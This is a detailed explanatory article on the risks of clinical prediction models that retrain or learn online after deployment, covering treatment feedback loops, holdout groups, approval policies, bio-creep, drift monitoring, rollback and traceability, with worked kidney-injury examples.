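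The study also compared ways of updating the model. The fastest method, a single step using only the newest batch of data, increased false positives the most. Refitting the model on the past year alone was also among the worst. The two best methods, a full refit and a single step, both used all the data, including the original training set. This suggests that discarding old data does more harm than updating in small steps.

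In a later study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of update frequency more directly. They used a non-medical dataset for predicting income and updated a model after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 records. More frequent updates gave significantly worse results when the model was trained only on a moving window of recent data, but frequency made no significant difference when all the old data was kept.

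Suppose 900 of 1,000 new patients would otherwise survive, but the model wrongly flags 180 of them (20%), and all 180 die. The new data then contain 180 false labels. These make up 1.6% of the training set if the developers add the 1,000 new records to 10,000 clean ones, but 18% if they train on the new records alone.

Larger neural networks deteriorated faster because they could fit the false labels more closely. Standard methods for limiting overfitting slowed the deterioration considerably, and so did choosing an alert threshold with fewer false positives at the start. A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the model's predictions, can't reveal the problem because the predictions don't affect anyone's care.

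Both studies by Adam and colleagues mostly assumed the worst case, in which clinicians always follow the model and every false prediction of death comes true. In the earlier study, false positives rose more slowly for some models when clinicians trusted the predictions less.

The best evidence from real use so far suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a system that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts to estimate how often an alert had prevented a bad outcome, then simulated retraining with a range of plausible rates. At the rate closest to actual use, about 10%, the loop changed the AUC by less than 2% per retraining, although the losses added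 up over time.

This is much less than the drop Vaid and colleagues found at only 5%. The two simulations used different models and assumptions, so neither figure will necessarily apply at another hospital. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the Vaid team recommends simulating each model's updating strategy at every site before using it there. This takes few resources, though the hospital would first have to guess how often its clinicians will act on the alerts and how well the treatment will work.

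### What online learning adds to the loop

In the retraining simulations above, models learned from outcomes they had influenced, and most were retrained in batches, as in offline learning. This feedback loop is therefore a problem for all three ways of updating a deployed model, unless they correct for treatment. Using overrides doesn't avoid it, because the confirmed outcomes used to check them also depend on treatment.

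Faster updating changes the result in the kidney example. Suppose the software learns online with a learning rate of 0.01, adjusts only b₀ and gets each outcome immediately. Patients who get an alert develop the injury 20% of the time, so the estimate falls from 40% and drops below 30% after about 310 patients. The alerts then stop, and the higher injury rate among untreated patients pushes the estimate back up. After that, the estimate hovers around 30%, and about half of patients get an alert.

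This works out at about 300 injuries per 1,000 patients, the same long-run average as retraining every six months. In this example, though, the harm starts sooner with online learning. Under six-monthly retraining, all of the first 1,000 patients would have been protected.

Online learning also makes the alerts arbitrary. When the estimate is near the 30% threshold, a few patients who happen to stay well can push it below, so the model gives no alert for the next patient. With offline retraining, injuries rise from 200 to 400 when a new version is released, which gives staff a date to investigate. Online learning produces a steadier injury rate, with no obvious point at which the problem began.

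The one advantage of the online learner's speed is that the ward never goes six months without alerts. Speed does not help in the ECMO case, because withholding treatment removes the evidence that would correct the model, and faster updates would only lead it to exclude these patients sooner.

Human review might catch either loop, but an ordinary release check could easily make things worse. For the first 1,000 treated patients, the old kidney model predicted 400 injuries but only 200 occurred, while the retrained version predicts 200. A committee that compared the two on recent records would approve the new version, leading to 200 extra injuries. To reject it, the reviewers would need to know that the alerts had caused the drop in injuries.

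Automatic safeguards based on recorded outcomes, such as Feng and colleagues' guarantee for online recalibration, have the same weakness. Online learning without review removes the pause in which someone could ask about treatment, and it may also rely more heavily on recent data the model has already affected. Retraining offline does not by itself solve either problem.

### Recording treatment and estimating untreated risk

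To correct for treatment, a hospital needs to know which patients were treated because of an alert. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking these patients promptly. This means recording each prediction, whether the clinician acted on it and what treatment followed. Clinicians may struggle to provide this, since a doctor already worried about a patient can't always say whether the alert changed her decision.

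Once these records exist, developers could leave the affected patients out of the training data. In 2020, Adam and colleagues found that dropping every patient the model had flagged worked nearly as well as removing only the false labels. But Vaid and colleagues found that similar measures didn't fully restore specificity. Dropping patients also removes the high-risk cases most needed for training. In the kidney example, every patient was flagged and treated, so no records would remain.

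Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule, dropping patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and concluded that it may help. In the kidney example, this rule would discard the 800 flagged patients who stayed well and keep the 200 who were injured. Together with the original 1,000 untreated patients, the data would include 600 injuries in 1,200 people, or a 50% risk. The alerts would continue, but the estimated risk would be too high.

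Another option is to add treatment as an input to the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that this can backfire. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk. Vaid and colleagues also found that models relied too heavily on an added input showing whether clinicians had acted on an earlier prediction.

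A more principled approach is to estimate what the patients' risk would have been without the treatment. If a trial has shown that the kidney treatment halves the risk, a recorded rate of 20% among treated patients implies an untreated risk of 40%, and the alerts should continue. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials.

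Ansari and colleagues apply the same idea to measuring a deployed model's performance. Their correction for the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who would develop the condition without the model's influence, is:

corrected PPV = recorded PPV − (effect of the model on the overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 1,000 flagged kidney patients are among 5,000 admissions. The recorded PPV is 20%, because 200 of them developed the injury. Treatment lowered the risk by 20 percentage points for the flagged patients, who are a fifth of all admissions, so the model lowered the overall rate by 4 points. Dividing this reduction by the share of admissions flagged and adding the result to the recorded PPV gives a corrected PPV of 20% + (4% ÷ 20%) = 40%, which matches the flagged patients' risk without treatment.

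The same method corrects sensitivity, the share of all injury cases that the model flags. If 100 of the 4,000 unflagged patients developed the injury, the model flagged 200 of the 300 recorded cases, or 67%. Without treatment, there would have been 500 cases, and the model would have flagged 400 of them, or 80%. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% and the recorded PPV by about 65% when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The corrected estimates closely followed the true values.

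The correction depends on knowing the effect of the treatment. Suppose the kidney treatment did nothing and the patients' risk had fallen to 20% because of drift. Analysts who believed the treatment halved the risk would still calculate a risk of 40% without treatment, and the hospital would continue giving a useless treatment. Observational data can help estimate the effect, but analysts can't test whether they have removed all the confounding.

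### Holding back alerts for a random group

A hospital can observe the untreated risk directly by withholding the alerts from a random group of patients. These patients still receive ordinary care, and developers train the next version of the model only on their outcomes.

If the kidney team holds back alerts for 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 40 of them will develop the injury, along with 180 of the other 900. The total is 220, 20 more than if everyone got an alert but 80 fewer than the average when the alerts switch on and off. If the group without alerts had only 50 patients, its observed injury rate would fall below 30% by chance about 5% of the time, and the alerts would wrongly stop. With 100 patients, this would happen about 1.5% of the time.

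Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how to choose the size of the group. It has to be large enough to make the model accurate for everyone, but not so large that too many people miss the model's benefits. They applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best group would contain about 10,000 women. A second method gave about 13,000, with almost the same expected number of pre-eclampsia cases. These figures are rough because they had to use synthetic data instead of the original patients' records.

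Under these assumptions, the best size for the holdout group grows with the square root of the population, so a health system four times as large needs to withhold alerts from only twice as many people. A small hospital would have to withhold them from a larger share of its patients.

One objection to withholding scores from a group of patients is that some of them will be harmed so that the model can stay accurate for others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, everyone eventually gets a less accurate score. They accept that this doesn't justify the practice where withholding a score from even one patient is unacceptable. Ansari and colleagues add that the practice becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on the alerts and the alerts become part of standard care. A hospital might reasonably withhold a new alert of uncertain benefit but refuse to withhold one that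 a trial has shown to save lives.

Hospitals can't avoid this choice by learning from flagged patients whom doctors didn't treat, because the doctors usually had reasons not to treat them. Doctors may also learn from the alerts which kinds of patients are in danger and start treating similar patients in the held-back group. Assigning whole wards or teams to work with or without the alerts would reduce this problem, but the wards or teams may differ in other ways.

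Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that held-back groups could also work with online learning. The kidney software would then update itself using only the outcomes of patients whose alerts it had withheld. With one patient in ten held back, it would have 100 usable outcomes every six months instead of 1,000, and would lose much of the speed that made online learning attractive.

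## Testing a model that keeps changing

Even when a hospital can adjust outcomes for the effects of treatment, it needs many patients to measure how well a model works. A model that updates after every patient will have changed many times by then, so the results apply to versions the hospital no longer uses.

Suppose a model looks for a condition that affects 2% of patients and catches 90% of cases. The hospital wants to know if this sensitivity has fallen to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, which correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 in the standard formula for the number of confirmed cases:

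n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

At 2% prevalence, finding 252 cases takes about 12,600 patients, or 126 days at 100 patients a day. A model that updates after every patient will have changed 12,600 times by then. The hospital will have measured only the average performance of those versions, each used on one patient. Smaller falls in performance take far longer to detect.

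| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 35 |
| 85% | 252 | 12,600 | 126 |
| 88% | 1,471 | 73,550 | 736 |

Kidney injury is more common. At an incidence of 16%, the hospital would have 252 cases after 16 days, but by then the model would have changed about 1,600 times. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that some other clinical outcomes may not be known for years.

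Monthly offline retraining has a milder form of the same problem, because staff replace each version before it has 126 days of results. But they can test a fixed version on stored cases before releasing it. Software could also run stored cases through an online learner after every update, though a test loses its value when developers or algorithms reuse the same cases too often.

### Testing the update rule or the range of models

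Developers can instead test the procedure that produces the versions. They fix the starting parameters, learning rate and limits in advance, then replay years of past admissions to see how the software would have behaved. They can also add artificial faults, such as a weekend of wrong creatinine results.

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) explains that researchers usually can't change an online algorithm's logic once a clinical trial has begun, so they need update rules that will run unattended. For this reason, a pilot study called MiWaves used a simple Bayesian method whose updates have an exact formula. This avoids the risk that a more complex calculation fails to converge on an answer.

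A replay can show that a rule usually works, but only for the kinds of drift developers have thought of. Even a rule that does well in 95 of 100 replays may perform as badly at a given hospital as it did in the other five.

The other option is to limit the models the software can reach and test the extremes. Suppose the kidney software can change only b₀, by no more than 0.5 in either direction, and the ward's alert threshold is 20%. At the lowest setting, nurses get alerts only for patients the original model scored at 29% or higher. At the highest setting, they get alerts for everyone it scored at 13% or higher. Staff can therefore test the original model at these two thresholds. The 29% threshold gives the lowest sensitivity any permitted version could have on the test patients, and the 13% threshold gives the most false alarms.

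This shortcut works because changing b₀ moves every prediction in the same direction. A small set of tests cannot cover a neural network whose weights can all change.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proves a related result for AI agents that carry out statistical tests. If an agent can follow only a fixed set of analyses, its false-positive rate can't exceed that of a rule that reports a positive whenever any of those analyses does. Developers can therefore test that rule once and replace the agent's language model without retesting, provided the permitted analyses stay the same.

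### Bio-creep

Release checks often allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one, because no test can show that two models are exactly equal. Suppose the allowance, called the non-inferiority margin, is 2 percentage points, and each of six updates lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points. With enough test data, all six pass. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, although a single update that lowered it by 9 points would have failed the same check.

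Drug researchers call this biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which researchers test the next one. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the non-inferiority margin partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. Software needs a similar link to the original evidence even more, because a company can release six updates far faster than it can develop six drugs.

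If the hospital also compared each version with the original, the second update would fail, since it would be 3 points below where the model started. But comparing only with the original isn't enough. If a model had improved from 80% to 90%, that test would allow the next update to drop to 78%.

Adding a comparison with the latest version prevents that sudden drop. But six small losses could still take the model from 90% to 81%, because 81% is better than the original. To protect the improvement, the hospital has to compare each new version with every version it has approved, or at least with the best of them.

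### Automatic approval policies

In 2019, an FDA discussion paper proposed letting manufacturers make agreed kinds of change without a new review, but left open how an automatic approval rule should work. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed and simulated several such rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A new version was acceptable if it was better on sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

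In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened switched each time. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

| What the policy compares a new version with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
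|---|---|---|
| Nothing (never updates) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing with the latest version alone gave the worst result in the first simulation and the best in the second. Comparing with the original alone prevented steady decline but gave up some of the later improvement. Only the last policy did well in both simulations.

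That policy also limits mistakes across many tests. Each test uses part of an error budget, which becomes available again after a set time. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In the simulations, the budget kept the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds to 0.2 or less. A variant allows more tests when the manufacturer shows that a version is clearly better than its predecessors.

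The guarantee assumes that the patient population doesn't change over time and that each test uses new, representative data with correct outcomes. It still roughly held when all the models became better or worse together, but it failed in a simulation where their ranking kept changing. There, the policy approved versions that looked better for a while but were worse on average. Sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for the model that never changed. Averaged over the whole run, it was 69%, compared with 71%. This limitation is awkward because changes in the patient population are the main reason to update a model.

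The careful policy did worse when the proposed models improved steadily with more training data. Its sensitivity averaged 83% over the run, compared with 92% for approving everything. Both policies ended above 95%, so the careful one mostly delayed the benefit. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

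*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses the assumption that patients do not change. Its method adjusts how readily it approves updates according to how well earlier approvals turned out. It can also make the model abstain, and clinicians would then have to decide without a prediction. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss, and the method keeps the average loss from exceeding that amount by more than a chosen margin.

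The method requires a limit on how quickly patients can change and a correctly recorded outcome for every patient in the monitoring sample. Like a regret guarantee, it limits average loss but doesn't protect each patient. If the kidney model's patients changed sharply, the model might meet the guarantee by abstaining most of the time, which would be safer than giving bad advice but of little use to the ward.

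### Reusing the same test patients

Labelled test cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse them for every update. They learn something about those particular patients from each result, even if it is only a pass or fail. If they keep the changes that pass and build on them, they gradually fit the model to chance features of the test set.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated using the same 100 test cases to evaluate 50 successive changes to a model. They started from the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A developer who learned only "approved" or "not approved" still got at least one inferior version approved 75% of the time. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 on the test data, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. This developer was deliberately searching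 for changes that would pass, so an honest team should do better, but an automated search could behave in much the same way.

The researchers propose revealing only whether each update passed and setting a stricter standard for each test. The simplest correction allows for every possible sequence of passes and failures, which means 32,767 possible tests for 15 updates, so good updates are very unlikely to pass. In a second simulation, where most updates were real improvements, this correction approved an average of two out of 15. A better method approved 5.5 by accounting for how similar successive versions were to an update plan the developer had written in advance. The final AUC was 0.80 with this method and 0.75 with the simple correction.

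Testing many candidate models on the same data raises the chance of approving a harmful one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the rules allowed. When they tested every candidate on the same data and released one that passed, a harmful model got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted chance of wrongly passing a model among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

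Small apparent gains are particularly suspect. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) defines a false improvement as an update that scores higher on the data used to choose it but no higher on new data. On 12 tasks built from past clinical data, accepting every apparent gain let in false improvements 20% of the time. Across five collections of mostly non-clinical data, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements when the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, compared with at most 4% when it exceeded two points.

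The paper's alternative divides the data into three parts. It chooses an update using two parts and tests it on the third, rotating until each part has been used for testing. An update passes only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. With this method, none of the updates accepted on the clinical tasks was a false improvement. However, these tasks came from only six sources, and an earlier run with fewer repetitions had failed one of the study's preset criteria.

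Using new test data for every update prevents the overfitting, but errors still accumulate. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 92%. Sun and colleagues therefore make the test stricter with each update. They set a limit on the chance of ever releasing a bad version, then allot about 61% of it to the first update, 15% to the second and 7% to the third. The shares never add up to more than the whole, so the chance stays below the limit however many updates developers propose.

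They tested this on an agent that decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance. The false-positive rate, which was meant to stay below 5%, reached 9.8% without the tests and at most 4.5% with them. With the tests, the agent kept 82% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. The method uses thousands of simulated datasets for which the right answer is known, and the guarantee covers only the situations that developers simulate. A hospital can't generate future kidney patients this way, and it has far too few real ones to test 12,600 versions separately.

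### Silent running

A hospital can run a new version on the same patients as the live model without showing anyone the new version's predictions. Suppose that out of every 100 cases, the live model catches six that the new version misses, and the new version catches one that the live model misses. The hospital would need about 170 confirmed cases to detect this 5-point difference. If it tested the two versions on separate groups of patients, it would need about 540 in each group.

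At 2% prevalence, collecting 170 cases still takes 85 days. An online learner keeps changing during that time, so silent running suits a candidate model that stays fixed. The hospital could let a hidden copy learn continuously and freeze a version for testing every few months, but this would amount to periodic retraining.

Silent running can't show how staff will respond. A new version may find more injuries but send so many alerts that nurses ignore them. The live model also distorts the comparison. If staff act on its alert and prevent an injury, the silent version's alert for the same patient looks false. Staff get no alert for patients flagged only by the silent version, so those patients' outcomes show more clearly whether the warning was justified.

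### Staged release

In a staged release, the hospital uses the new version on one ward or a small share of patients before extending it to the rest. This limits how many people a bad version can harm and lets the hospital see how staff react to the alerts.

The early stages show little about accuracy. If 5% of patients get the new version, that means five people a day and one true case every ten days, so collecting 252 cases would take almost seven years. A month at this stage is long enough to detect a crash, a missing input or a flood of alerts, but not a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The first ward may also differ from later ones. A kidney model that works well in general medicine could fail in intensive care, where many patients already have unusual creatinine levels.

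Testing a model one ward at a time is even harder if it learns online, because it changes during its trial on the first ward. If each ward's copy keeps learning separately, then after a few weeks one copy's success is weak evidence that the others work well.

### Drift alarms

Because outcomes arrive late, many alarms monitor the model's inputs or predictions instead. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). Software sorts patients into groups, such as low, medium and high predicted risk, and compares the present share in each group with the earlier share:

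PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the kidney model used to place 70% of patients at low risk, 20% at medium and 10% at high, and it now places 50%, 25% and 25%. The PSI is about 0.22. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes 0.2 as the usual threshold in financial services, while *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives 0.25 as an example for medical AI. This change would trigger an alert at the first threshold but not at the second.

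Neither threshold shows whether the model has become less accurate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that a change in predictions doesn't by itself establish worse performance. The hospital may have admitted sicker patients, and the model may have recognised them correctly. A missed decline is more dangerous than a false alarm, and an alarm that tracks only inputs and predictions can miss a decline caused by concept drift, such as the change in the wards' fluid protocol.

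*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested two alarms on simulated drift in mental-health data. The first monitored 22 inputs. It occasionally went off even before the drift began, and its alerts didn't correspond to the amount of drift. Some false alarms are expected with so many inputs, since 22 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one 68% of the time. The second alarm monitored precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct. It went off soon after performance fell if outcomes were available immediately, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulation.

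When a model updates itself, its predictions can shift because the patients have changed or because the model has. Running a fixed set of old cases through the model at intervals can help separate these causes. If the answers to identical cases differ, the model has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this for AI systems that judge the output of other clinical AI, but warns that fixed cases can't show whether a system is reliable for current patients. Clinicians also need to review new cases, including ones the system rejected.

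Such reviews can use a small random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has cleared as normal without a radiologist. The sample has to be large enough to find rare errors. If one in 200 cleared X-rays is abnormal, a sample of 100 will contain no abnormal ones 61% of the time.

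Some newer methods avoid waiting for a radiologist. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of separate models that examine each brain scan alongside a commercial haemorrhage detector. How much they agree indicates how far to trust the detector's answer, and doubtful scans can go to a radiologist for review. This could catch a single bad prediction immediately, but models with similar training may make the same mistake.

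Another method uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's predictions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cautions that the extracted diagnoses can be wrong, so the hospital has to check the language model as well.

Hospitals appear to do much less monitoring than these proposals require. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. In radiology, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring often relies on informal comments from users, retrospective audits and reports of harm. A nurse's complaint may reveal a sudden fault, but these methods are poorly suited to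 detecting a 5-point fall in sensitivity.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a loss of performance large enough to matter, and finally testing which groups of patients it affects. They leave the shortage of labels at each stage as an open problem. Their sequence would miss some failures if the first test covered only inputs.

An alarm doesn't identify the right repair. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that the fault may lie in how software prepares the data. If a laboratory has changed its creatinine units, engineers should correct the conversion. An online learner that has already adjusted its weights to the wrong units will make errors again once the conversion is corrected.

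### Subgroup checks

Dolin and colleagues and *TRIAGE* both warn that stable overall figures can hide a decline in some groups, so hospitals need to check each group separately. This takes longer for small groups because they supply fewer cases. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, the test that took 126 days would take 1,260, or almost three and a half years.

With so little data, releasing an update whenever a test fails to detect harm is unsafe. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an update lowers a group's score by 20 points, the permitted loss is 5 points and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. A rule that releases the update unless harm is statistically clear would release it 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that the loss is within the limit would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

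One simulated update helped 31 groups but lowered another group's score by 2.2 points, just beyond the permitted loss of 2. With 512 test cases per group, the first rule released the update in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The violation was tiny, so the first rule wouldn't necessarily miss larger harms as often. But adding groups made that rule more lenient, because the usual correction for multiple tests then requires stronger evidence of harm in each group.

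The stricter rule makes good updates harder to release. If a safe update has an 80% chance of passing in each of eight groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 17% chance of passing in all eight. The tests also can't protect a group that nobody thought to define, such as patients whose records show both a rare kidney disease and a particular drug.

### Limits on parameter change

A limit on each update doesn't stop bio-creep. If the kidney software can lower b₀ by at most 0.001 per patient, 800 patients can lower it by 0.8, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 10%. At 100 patients a day, this takes eight days. The hospital also needs a limit on the total change from the original model, and only a person should be able to reset that limit.

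Such a limit can block a necessary correction. If the true risk falls from 20% to 10%, software that can lower b₀ by only 0.5 will stop at about 13% and continue to overestimate the risk. Stopping there may be right if the software also alerts staff, since a model that has reached its limit needs investigation.

In a neural network, the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect. A small change to many weights can alter the predictions for a rare disease while leaving most patients' results the same. Developers can instead limit how much the predictions change, but they can check this only on the cases they have.

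### Automatic rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the current one fails. It works well for sudden faults with a known start. In the earlier example of a creatinine analyser that read too high over a weekend, restoring Friday's parameters would fix the model at once, whereas correcting it through further learning would take hundreds of patients. The hospital also has to remove the false results from the data, or the software may learn from them again.

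Rollback can't help patients who have already been harmed. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, the hospital needs 252 cases to have even an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and by then the model will have missed about 13 more cases than it would have at 90%. A trigger that requires less evidence would act sooner, but it would more often discard good updates by chance.

Zhang and colleagues use a related safeguard before release, which keeps the current model unless an update passes every test. When they tried it on images of handwritten digits, there was too little data to show that no group had become worse off, so it kept the old model in every run, even when the update was more accurate on average.

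If patients have changed since the old model's release, rolling back to it may replace a new error with an old one, and a fully automatic system could switch between two bad versions. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends "stop rules" and a named owner for monitoring. For the kidney model, stopping would mean turning off the alerts and having staff review creatinine results themselves, which works only if the ward still has enough people who know how to do it.

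## Traceability, consent and responsibility when a model changes itself

Even if the tests work and the kidney model's average accuracy improves every month, it will still miss some patients. Better average accuracy does not resolve the questions that the family of a man it missed may have: which version assessed him, whether his doctor could have known that the model had changed, whether he had agreed to help train it, and who should pay.

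### Reconstructing one decision

In March, the model estimates a man's risk of kidney injury at 19%. The ward's threshold is 20%, so no alert appears, and he loses kidney function. He complains in October. The model updates after every patient and sees 100 patients a day, so it has changed about 21,000 times since March.

To find out what happened, investigators need the model's parameters at the time of the prediction, the inputs exactly as the software received them (including units and missing values), the output, the threshold, and a record of whether anyone saw an alert. They also need a record of which outcomes changed the parameters, in what order and by how much. If the system is an agent that keeps notes, they need the notes it retrieved for the patient.

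With offline retraining, investigators can trace a model largely by its version number. *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered* notes that continuous learning changes software "without controlled software version releases", so investigators have no number to look up unless the developers treat every update as a version.

Storing a copy of the model for every patient is a problem only for large models. A kidney model with 20 parameters takes up about 160 bytes, so the copies come to 6 megabytes a year. Copies of a neural network with ten million weights would need about 1.5 terabytes a year, which a hospital could afford. Copies of a language model with 70 billion weights would need about 5,000 terabytes a year.

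For large models, the hospital could save the weights once a night and replay the day's updates when it needs to recover the model used for a particular decision. The replay must use the same data in the same order. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that even a change of order can produce a substantially different model. If the hospital has since deleted one patient's record, the replay may not reproduce that day's model.

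With complete records, investigators can also run the model's original version on the man's inputs. Suppose it gives him a 24% risk, which would have triggered an alert. The difference between that and the risk he was actually given corresponds to a fall of 0.3 in b₀. But investigators may not find a faulty update, because the fall is the sum of hundreds of tiny steps, most of them from patients who did stay well. They could establish from the log that learning removed the alert, but not that anyone made a mistake.

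Logging and versioning answer most of this objection, at least for small models. Offline retraining needs the same records, and so does a locked model, since nobody can reconstruct its decisions without the inputs. Online learning mainly increases the number of versions.

### A better model and a worse team

A nurse who has to decide immediately whether to trust an alert relies on her experience of when the model tends to be right. An update can make that experience misleading, and a log doesn't help her at that moment.

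Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with paid online workers in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Each worker sorted 150 box-like objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also give up the reward in exchange for an answer that was certain to be right. Accepting all of the advice earned nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning where Marvin went wrong (on blue squares, for example).

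Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the new version made no new kinds of error, and the workers' results improved. In another, it made mistakes on objects it used to get right. The workers in this group did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80% because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

This can happen because of the payoffs. The table shows the average earnings per object for a worker who knew exactly where the old version failed, in the extreme case where the incompatible version makes all its errors on objects for which she used to trust the old one.

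| Marvin's version | She keeps her old rule | She learns the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, no update | 3.2 cents | – |
| 85% accurate, no new errors | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 85% accurate, all errors new | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

The better model can earn her at most 0.2 cents more per object, but it costs her 3 cents per object until she notices the change.

The experiment deliberately used a task in which nobody could be an expert, and workers saw the result after every object. Nurses know a lot about patients, which might protect them, but they learn whether a kidney alert was right only after two days, if at all. The researchers tested a single sudden update and didn't test whether people find a long series of small changes easier or harder to follow.

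To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In one study, researchers trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 examples, then retrained it on 5,000. Its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the new version got 60% of the old version's correct cases wrong. For a neural network, the score was 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a far bigger change than most updates. Adding a penalty for new errors during training made updates more compatible, with little loss of accuracy up to a point and growing losses beyond it.

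Another approach fits the penalty to each user's experience. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that this gave a better trade-off on average, though results varied widely between users. In a hospital, this approach could mean a separate model for each doctor, which would make every other problem in this section harder.

The later clinical work concerns models that rank patients. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, paired intensive care patients who died with ones who survived. Their score is the share of the old model's correctly ranked pairs that the new model also ranks correctly, so it doesn't depend on an alert threshold.

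Choosing among 150 ordinary updates gave a score of 0.947. Training with a penalty for newly misranked pairs raised the score to 0.966 and removed about a third of the new errors. The AUC fell by 0.009, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the method may have reduced accuracy. The researchers didn't test it with clinicians, and nobody yet knows how large a difference in this score a doctor would notice.

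It is also unclear which old version of an online learner the score should use. Each version may be almost identical to the one before it, but a nurse who returns from three weeks' leave remembers the model as it was 2,100 updates ago. If the model starts getting wrong 0.5% of the cases it still gets right each day, and never recovers them, after 100 days it gets right only 61% of the cases it originally got right. This is the same problem as bio-creep, except that the model drifts from the nurse's expectations rather than from its original accuracy.

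A notice that the model has changed doesn't resolve the objection, because the nurse still doesn't know which patients the change affects. Releasing fixed versions a few months apart would help more, since staff would have time to learn each one, but weekly offline releases would cause much the same problem as online learning.

### Explaining what changed

Staff would adapt faster if they understood the change, but Hatherley argues that they often can't. He uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts who inspect a system can't tell why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily right, so she has to reconcile the two with each other as well as with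 her own judgement.

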